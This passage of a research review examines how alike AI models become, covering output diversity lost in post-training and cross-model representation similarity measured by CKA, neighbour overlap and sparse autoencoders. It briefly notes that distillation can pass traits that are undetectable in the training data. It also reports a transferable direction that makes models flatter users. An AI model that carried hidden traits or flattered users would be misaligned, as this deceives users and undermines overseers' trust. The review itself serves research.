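Subliminal learning therefore limits how similar distillation can make different model families. If a company trains its own base model on Claude's answers, the model could pick up anything those answers show, such as facts, methods, phrasing and mistakes. It should be much less likely to pick up traits that the answers do not show. Within a family, a developer that trains one assistant on another's outputs could pass on a trait that no one could detect by reading the data. Open weights extend this risk across organisations, because one developer can build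 on another's model, as Ai2's Tülu 3 does with Meta's Llama 3.1. The experiments covered only a handful of traits and models, so they do not rule out hidden transfer between families.

### Where a model's answers narrow

Most research on post-training examines intra-model similarity, which is how alike one model's answers to the same prompt are. High intra-model similarity does not imply high inter-model similarity, the likeness between different models' answers, because two models can each become repetitive while giving different answers from each other.

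Karouzos and colleagues followed the variety of Olmo 3's answers through post-training. Ai2 has released the model at each stage, in three versions that share a base model with 7 billion parameters. Two of them, Think and Instruct, went through three stages:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), or training on pairs of a better and a worse answer;
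- reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

A third version, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories, the researchers collected 16 answers per model. They used a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They measured diversity as the average distance between the vectors. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

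| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during SFT, when it learned from the worked solutions of just two teachers. A larger share of Instruct's loss occurred during DPO. Instruct's SFT stage started from the already narrowed Think model and restored some diversity, probably because its examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data, rather than the method alone, determine when diversity collapses, and they advise developers to use more than two teachers. But the Instruct SFT data also leave out written reasoning and include examples of calling software functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Both versions also ended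 up with about the same diversity.

Think did not regain its variety when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, so the narrowing is in the model's weights. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The RL-Zero models stayed varied but answered only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. Counting only correct answers left less than 10 percent of the diversity loss on one coding test, but 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

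The loss of variety is clearer in stories. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while Think and Instruct produced about 2.6. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so readers may well get better stories that are much less varied.

### Favourites that exist before post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowing starts earlier, in pretraining, and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. They first collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. After SFT, the average similarity among a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by answer similarity also changed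 little between stages, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

This means the narrowing happened during or before SFT, but the comparison can't show which because it leaves out the base models. The prompts also came from a set already known to produce similar answers, so the similarity scores don't show how similar the models' answers typically are.

Fortier and colleagues then ran SFT themselves on the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 metaphors was about the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model still had a favourite image for four of them, such as a river for time. It could not have copied these favourites from the fine-tuning metaphors.

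A follow-up experiment added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of new metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1 to 12 percent. The model did not adopt deliberately odd food metaphors at all. After training on a comparison of time to a sandwich, it still most often wrote that time is a river.

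The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up shows that this is too strong, because the model learned the odd image for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it. That is still very few in a set of about a thousand examples, and developers use millions of examples. The results better support the narrower claim that fine-tuning moves a model towards what it already favours much more easily than towards something new.

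Finally, the researchers tested base models directly. The models gave varied answers when simply asked to complete a metaphor, such as comparing time to a rubber band or a worm. The answers became much more uniform when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help" in front of the same request. The table shows each base model's most common image with this opening, and the share of its 100 metaphors that used it.

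| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

This is the study's most useful result for comparing developers, because it involves base models from three organisations. All three models had the same favourite metaphor for doubt and for language, two shared a favourite for time, and their images for hope were closely related. There was no such agreement for nostalgia. Five topics are a narrow basis for a general claim, and the favourites also depend on the prompt. When the researchers put three well-known metaphors in the prompt, the answers also converged, but replacing those with metaphors from nature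 shifted the images towards mist, seeds and fog.

Some of the similarity that Fortier and colleagues trace to pretraining may have begun in the post-training of older models, because recent web text contains many chatbot answers. An opening like "Sure! Happy to help" may prompt a base model to imitate those answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining text may have contained more material resembling assistant answers. They did not examine the pretraining text directly, and their preliminary analysis found that how often phrases occur in such text does not by itself predict which answers converge.

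### Pretraining or post-training?

These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Karouzos and colleagues show that a base model gives varied answers when nothing steers it, and that most of this variety disappears in post-training. Fortier and colleagues show that the answers a model favours after post-training are often already present in the base model. Pretraining therefore seems to supply the likely answers, and post-training seems to determine how often the model gives the most likely one. This process makes models from different companies more alike only if their most likely answers are the same, as they are for doubt but not for nostalgia.

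*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured inter-model similarity directly by comparing Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 after each training stage. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference training made the two models' answers more similar in meaning, even though most of the narrowing within each model had happened by then.

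By contrast, the models developed different conventions during SFT, such as whether an answer uses headings and how it opens and closes, and these differences had grown further by the end of reinforcement learning. Their use of lists, however, became more similar. Post-training can thus make two assistants' answers more similar in content but easier to tell apart by their form.

Ai2 ran both pipelines, so similar data and methods may explain much of the convergence in meaning. The two models also have different base models. A cleaner test would compare two unrelated base models given identical post-training with two copies of one base model given unrelated kinds of post-training, to see which pair ends up more alike.

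The existing evidence suggests that models get the content they share from pretraining, and that post-training makes each model repeat it so often. This evidence comes mainly from open-ended writing by models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. None of these studies tested whether models from different developers start to miss the same questions before or after post-training.

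## How internal representations are compared across models

Models trained on largely the same text may process it in similar ways. Researchers test this by comparing the vectors that two models compute for the same input. This requires open weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them far smaller than the leading closed ones.

### Why the numbers do not line up

Comparing two models' vectors number by number, the first with the first and the second with the second, fails because nothing in training determines which position holds which information. If a developer shuffled the positions and rearranged the weights to match, the network would give exactly the same outputs. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, call such differences trivial and give flipped signs as another example. Two models'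 vectors also often have different lengths, which leaves some numbers with no counterpart.

Here is a made-up case with vectors of two numbers.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Dog | (3, 2) | (2, −3) |
| Tuesday | (−2, 4) | (4, 2) |

Model B's vectors are model A's with the two numbers swapped and one sign flipped, and no number in A matches the one in the same position in B. In both models, the distance from cat to dog is 1 and the distance from cat to Tuesday is about 5.8. Researchers compare how each model relates items to one another because swaps, flips and rotations leave those relations unchanged.

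### Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA

One common score looks only at which items are closest together. A researcher runs the same *n* items through both models and finds each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each. The nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

*N*_A(*i*) is the set of item *i*'s neighbours in model A, and the bars denote the number of items in both sets. If an item's three nearest neighbours are b, c and d in one model and b, d and e in the other, the models share b and d, so the overlap for that item is 2/3. If each model's neighbours were random, the average overlap would be *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.005 for 10 neighbours among 2,048 texts.

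Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, near or far. Put one model's vectors in a matrix *X*, with a row for each item, and the other's in *Y*, and subtract each column's average. Then:

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This amounts to making a table for each model of how similar every item is to every other, and measuring how closely the two tables match. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each model gives only one number per item, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if three items get −1, 0 and 1 from one model and −1, −1 and 2 from the other, CKA is 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75.

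CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can give different results for the same models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred overlap because CKA also depends on how a model relates unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Overlap is therefore less strict, since two models can give every item the same neighbours and still arrange the groups of neighbours quite differently.

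### Stitching two networks together

Both scores describe geometry, and similar geometry doesn't guarantee that one network could use the other's vectors. Model stitching tests this directly. A researcher takes the first layers of model A and the last layers of model B, freezes both, and trains a simple linear map to join them:

input → early layers of A → linear map → late layers of B → output

If the combined network performs well, B's later layers can use the output of A's earlier layers once the map has converted it. The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to do part of the task itself.

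In the best-known early test, from 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together image-recognition networks. According to Huh and colleagues, a network trained on photographs of objects could be joined to one trained on photographs of places and still perform well, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Later researchers connected an image network to a language model through a single linear map, and the combined model could answer questions about pictures.

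### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues generalized from such results to propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which much of the later work either builds on or disputes. It holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and goals differ, and even when some learn from images and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the model must infer what casts them.

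Their first experiment compared 78 vision models. They counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could solve, grouped the models by that count, and measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group on 1,000 photographs. Models that solved more tasks represented the photographs more similarly. However, 56 of the 78 were fairly small networks, each trained on a different collection of images, and at least nine of those collections were synthetic. A network that has seen only synthetic images would probably both do badly on photographs and represent them oddly, so training data may explain the result as much as ability does.

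The second experiment compared vision models with language models. The researchers ran 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. They tried every pairing of layers and kept the best score. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear.

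The trend was clear, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for a single pairing of layers, and somewhat more for the best of many. The match is therefore above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is noise or a major difference. They found only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind, and it became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbours. The similarity between models seems to be mostly in which things are close together.

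Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Task breadth.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that must do more have fewer solutions to choose from.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it.
- **Simplicity bias.** The researchers expect neural networks' preference for simple solutions to be stronger in larger models.

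They also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some models learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In the best solution to that task, the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant:

log [ *P*(*a*,*b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

This value is high when *a* and *b* occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event produced exactly one image and one word, images would occur together exactly as often as the matching words, so a model trained on images and a model trained on words would learn the same similarities. To illustrate this, the researchers built one map of colours from how often pixel colours appear near each other in photographs, and others from language models' vectors for 20 colour words. The maps looked roughly alike and resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

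The researchers first acknowledge that real images and sentences do not match one to one. A sentence can't convey everything about seeing a solar eclipse, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, language and vision models matched more closely when captions were more detailed. The researchers add that convergence is not visible in some fields, such as robotics, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may never converge. They also note that AI researchers often use the same hardware and want AI to resemble human thinking, which could make models alike even if other designs would work as well.

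Later studies dispute whether the reported trends survive controls for model size, model depth and the scores of untrained networks. The 2024 experiments also provide little evidence about how similar two language models are, because they compared vision models with one another and with language models.

### Matching layers of different language models

Wolfram and Schein directly compared 24 open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, recorded the last token's vector after every layer, and used these vectors to find each text's ten nearest neighbours at each layer. For each pair of models, they then calculated how much these sets of neighbours overlapped between every layer of one model and every layer of the other.

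One of the texts was an article about ice climbing. Seven of its ten neighbours were the same at layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. These seven had no obvious connection to climbing, but many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Near the end of the networks, at layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, six of the ten were the same. But the neighbours at Llama's layer 30 were completely different from those at its layer 10. For this text, each model was more similar to the other model at a corresponding stage than to itself at a different stage.

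In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did, and the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for adjacent layers being alike. The correspondence is loose. For example, layer 10 of Llama corresponds to layer 20 of Gemma, although the first is about a third of the way through its model and the second about halfway. The pattern also holds for Falcon Mamba, which uses a state-space design instead of attention, so it does not require models to handle earlier tokens by the same mechanism. Nine of the 24 models are Llamas and six are Gemmas, but the result also holds for pairs from different companies.

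The pattern depends on the input. With random strings of characters, early and late layers all tended to group strings by their last few characters, and the correspondence between depths vanished. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B were alike at all depths on web text, but their later layers differed much more on prompts containing instructions.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found a similar split across model families. They gave 800 reasoning problems to instruction-tuned models and measured CKA at the last token of each problem. The main comparison covered 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two larger models served as a check. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first use a layer's vectors to predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between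 models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

This seems to conflict with Wolfram and Schein, who found late layers of different models about as alike as early ones. The studies measured similarity differently, but the difference in inputs may matter more. Wolfram and Schein used mostly base models and ordinary web text, whereas Usama and Chang gave assistants problems to solve. If post-training mainly changes what late layers do with instructions, as the Gemma comparison suggests, both results could be right.

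Usama and Chang also found that the models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Pairs of models that gave different answers had higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Two models can therefore represent a question in nearly the same way and still answer it differently, so high CKA is no evidence that they will make the same mistakes.

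### Translating between embedding spaces

A stricter test is whether one model's vectors can be converted into another's without knowing which vectors represent the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They embedded a million short passages with one model and a million different passages with another. Their method, vec2vec, learned to translate between the two models' vectors from these unmatched collections.

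Vec2vec maps both sets of vectors into a common space and out again. It trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones. A translated vector could look genuine but match the wrong text, so vec2vec has two further requirements: a vector translated there and back must return to where it started, and translation must preserve the similarities between vectors. When the researchers removed any one of these requirements, the translations failed.

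The test was whether a translated vector was closer to the same text's vector in the target model than to the vectors of 8,191 other texts. The ranges below cover the different pairs of models.

| Models and texts | Correct without translation | Correct with vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Both built on BERT, an older Google model | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Built on different models | 0% | 82–100% |
| Built on different models, medical records | 0% | 1–60% |
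| One is CLIP, which also learned from images | not comparable | 0–72% |

The second row is the main evidence, because success there required finding structure shared by otherwise unrelated vectors. The models in the first row match even without translation, probably because they started from the same weights. In an easier test with 1,024 texts, vec2vec also translated between GTE (one of the small BERT models) and a Qwen embedding model 37 times its size, with 92 percent accuracy in one direction and 88 percent in the other.

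Finding such a translation is difficult. In a reliability test with a fixed amount of training, only 3 of 15 attempts succeeded for models built on different networks, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts for their main results. These failures don't undermine the claim that a translation exists. The drop on medical records, however, means that the translations they found work best on the kind of text used in training. Developers train embedding models specifically to put texts with similar meanings close together, so some agreement between them is built in. They don't train a chatbot's internal vectors for that goal, so these results may not carry over to chatbots.

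### Shared features

Other researchers look for individual concepts that two models both represent. A single number in a model's vector usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, because a model represents more concepts than its vectors have positions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that separates them. It converts each vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

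list = σ(*Wx* + *b*), rebuilt *x* = *W*′ × list

Here σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, and training adjusts *W*, *W*′ and *b* to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. Each entry in the list is called a feature and ideally is active for only one concept, such as months or anger.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from two models that were active on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly. Their main score, SVCCA, reduces each set of vectors to its most important directions and measures how strongly the best-matching directions correlate. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B it was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired features at random. A stricter score based on the distances between features was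 only 0.195. They had also typically kept only about a fifth of the pairs before scoring. Every comparison was between models from one family, such as two Gemmas, so the study supports a common core of features among related models but doesn't show whether competitors' models share one.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of 32,768 features to serve four base models from competing developers, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.2, Ai2's OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model has its own conversion into and out of the shared set. The shared features explained 96.6 percent as much of the variation in the models' vectors as four separate autoencoders did. When the 128 most active features were selected independently for each model on the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four.

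Some of this agreement comes from the method, because training rewards features that work for all four models. Ognev and colleagues therefore also trained a separate autoencoder for each model and matched the features afterwards. For each feature, they compared the 50 places in the text where it was most active in one model with the 50 in another. Typically, 37 of the 50 places coincided with shared training, compared with 15 for the matched features and essentially none by chance. The true overlap probably lies between 15 and 37, since separately trained autoencoders often find different features even in the same model.

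Ognev and colleagues also added a new model, Qwen3.5-2B, to the shared set by freezing the features and training only the conversion for that model. Qwen3.5-2B uses linear attention in three of every four layers. The frozen features explained 97 percent as much of the variation in its vectors as its own autoencoder did. But a feature that is active on the same text in different models can affect their output differently. Scores for features' effects on output correlated at only 0.48 between models, which Ognev and colleagues call partial alignment.

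Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested whether a direction found in one model has the same effect in another. They compared the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. They found a direction that made Llama flatter the user when added to its vectors. They used the crosscoder's shared features to translate this direction into Qwen's vectors, and adding it there made Qwen flatter the user in a very similar way.

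The same crosscoder found features present in only one of the two models. One in Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Standard crosscoders tend to miss such features because training favours ones that help with both models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also concludes that the standard method overestimates what two models have in common when their vectors differ substantially. Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed this by reserving 5 percent of the features for one model or the other. They chose that percentage in advance, so it is not an estimate of how much the two models differ.

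## Whether representational convergence survives statistical controls

A similarity score means little without knowing what unrelated models would score. For CKA, this baseline can be high and tends to rise with model size, so larger models can look more alike even when their representations are not. In 2026, several teams retested the Platonic representation hypothesis with controls for this baseline and disagreed about how much of the hypothesis is still supported.

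### How unrelated vectors get high scores

The dispute began in February, when Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, described two sources of inflation. One is a model's width, meaning the length of its vectors. Suppose two models' vectors for the same *n* items are pure noise, with *d* numbers each. The top of the CKA formula adds up *d*² squared terms, one for each pairing of a number in one model with a number in the other. In a finite sample none of these terms is exactly zero, so their sum grows quickly with *d*. For noise that is equally strong in all directions, the score comes to about:

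CKA ≈ *d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 items, vectors of 512 random numbers score about 0.33 and vectors of 4,096 score 0.8. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so in both models every item is about equally unlike every other item, and the two tables of similarities match. Real models' vectors vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which lowers the baseline but doesn't remove it. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and items.

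Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer networks have 6,400. Even if all the scores are noise, the highest of 6,400 will tend to be higher than the highest of 576. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects raise their scores.

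### A baseline from shuffled items

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when the items no longer correspond. For pictures and captions, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture gets a random one. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
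4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times.
5. Sort the real score together with the 200 shuffled ones and take the 191st of the 201 values, about 95 percent of the way up, as the threshold *c*.
6. Rescale the real score to (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*), or to zero if it is below *c*.

Shuffling preserves the models' vectors, widths and depths, and removes only the match between items. Calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 into 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, and into 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5. When Gröger and colleagues tried the method on random numbers, raw CKA rose with width and the number of layers, while the calibrated score stayed at zero.

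### The Aristotelian view

They then reran the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues had used. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | All pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
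| Procrustes | How well one set of vectors fits the other after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which ten items are nearest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After calibration, neighbour overlap kept its trend, but the scores that use all the items lost much of theirs. The models also showed no agreement on the distances between nearby items. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on a common overall geometry. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

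The result is a bigger problem for later studies that treated rising CKA as a sign of convergence than for the original evidence. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA and relied on neighbour overlap, which passed the test.

### Neighbours in larger collections

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) also questioned the neighbour evidence. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree on them for lack of closer alternatives. The researchers kept the same 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million.

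One of their illustrations shows why. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car, so their choices are sensible but different. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbours, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that overlap rises as language models get stronger, but that this rise levels off among recent models.

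In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. The tenth-nearest neighbour is closer in a larger collection, so the same score tests a finer distinction. They measured how fast overlap falls as a collection of photographs grows from 256 to 16,384. If two models were unrelated, each doubling would halve their overlap. Each doubling cut the overlap by about a third between vision and language models and by about 14 percent between two vision models. It made almost no difference for copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

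These accounts are compatible. Vision and language models agree on coarse groupings but much less on fine ones. The more relevant finding for competing language models is that agreement between models of the same kind holds up much better, although agreement is easiest to find among copies trained with the same recipe.

### Shared relations and shared distances

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Overlap is local and depends only on which items are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tries to separate these differences with a global score that ignores distances. The score compares two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the items at the smallest total length. For 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023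 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

After calibration, this score also generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the same 204 model pairs was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that models converge in their relations at both scales, not only in local neighbourhoods as the Aristotelian view holds.

They next required the distances to agree as well. Each shared neighbour or link got a weight:

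weight = exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ)

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two models' distances for that pair of items, each rescaled to allow for differences in overall size. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows the share of the original alignment that remained.

| τ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap left | Spanning-tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
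| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The formula itself produces some decline, as You and colleagues acknowledge. They put more weight on the trend with model size, which flattened as the test became stricter. The result in the last row also looks worse than it is, because at that setting even a 10 percent difference counts as almost complete disagreement. The middle row is roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by about 10 percent.

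The claim about global structure is weaker than the one about distances. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so much of it is local. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links, which join clusters of neighbours, overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs, but this overlap had no established trend with model size. The spanning tree therefore adds little evidence that global structure converges as models grow.

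### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues also argue that the loss of the CKA trend may come from the way Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer because it depends on how many directions a layer's vectors effectively use. The highest shuffled score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best and give the highest real score.

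Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. Calibration turns these scores into 0.38 and 0.31, so the large model looks less aligned. But if the layers that produced its 0.55 score had a chance level of only 0.20, correcting for that level would have given 0.44, and the large model would still look more aligned.

The researchers tested this by comparing each of four families of open language models with 17 vision models. The table shows the average rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA.

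| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, the one family where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. It also barely changed with debiased CKA, a version of the score that averages zero for unrelated vectors. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

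That seems right, although the case against the earlier result is not conclusive. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each in this test, too few for a statistically significant trend. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The results also depend on how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing models. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth reversed for CKA (0.70 to −1.00) and even for neighbour overlap (0.84 to −0.92), the trend that everyone accepts.

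To explain why the teams disagree, Shi and colleagues order the tests by strength in a lattice. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Models with identical distances between items must rank all pairs of items by distance in the same order, and models with the same ranking must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. Neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other. On this account, the Platonic hypothesis is that models agree on the strongest tests, but the evidence for it comes from tests near the bottom of the lattice.

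According to their lattice representation hypothesis, details of training also affect which similarity tests independently trained models reliably pass. In one experiment, they trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and rebuild their inputs. With plain training, none of the 48 pairs passed a strict CKA test at any sample size they tried. When they added a standard penalty on large weights, agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples. Networks this simple are a weak guide to large language models, for which nobody has shown the same effect.

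### Comparing language models with each other

Most of this dispute concerns pictures and captions, but two studies from late 2026 compare language models directly. They show that the degree of similarity between models is a separate question from whether that similarity increases with size.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares 16 models, ranging from GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each pair of models, Wu and Khosla ranked the distances between sentences in each model and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only each sentence's closest neighbours (0.5 percent of the set). Part of that drop may occur because distances between nearby sentences fall in a narrow range, so small differences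 easily change their ranking.

Wu and Khosla's finding that agreement is stronger globally than locally can hold alongside the Aristotelian view, though it looks like the reverse. Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked which kind is stronger within a given pair of models.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 base models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured similarity using debiased CKA on 1,456 words that were in every model's vocabulary. Similarity between models from different families averaged 0.76. They also compared what they call J-spaces. A model's J-space contains, for each word, the direction in which the model's internal vector would have to move to make that word more likely in the output. J-space similarity was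 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. It rose with model size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off.

This is the best evidence here on competing developers' models. It supports a fairly high level of similarity that width cannot explain, but it does not support the idea that similarity keeps growing with model size.

### Untrained networks

Usama and Chang had used a different control in May. They gave their 800 reasoning problems to untrained, randomly weighted versions of their 14 main models and compared the results with those from the trained models.

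| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Average overlap of five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes models less alike. They did not calibrate their CKA scores, but the higher similarity among untrained networks is probably not an artefact of width. Those networks also had higher neighbour overlap than trained ones, and the chance level for that measure is only about 0.006.

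The interpretation is less secure because an untrained network does not provide a chance baseline. Random weights scramble a text's vector but can still keep similar texts close together. Two untrained networks given the same 800 problems may therefore group them by length or shared words rather than meaning. Some of the similarity between the networks comes from the problems rather than the architecture.

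The average CKA between models before the first layer, 0.000, also fits this explanation. Usama and Chang attribute this score to different vocabularies, but uncorrected CKA should be above zero even for noise. A score of exactly zero would make sense if every prompt ended with the same token, since the researchers recorded only the last token's vector. Differences between problems would then reach that position only through attention, which in an untrained network does little more than average the earlier tokens.

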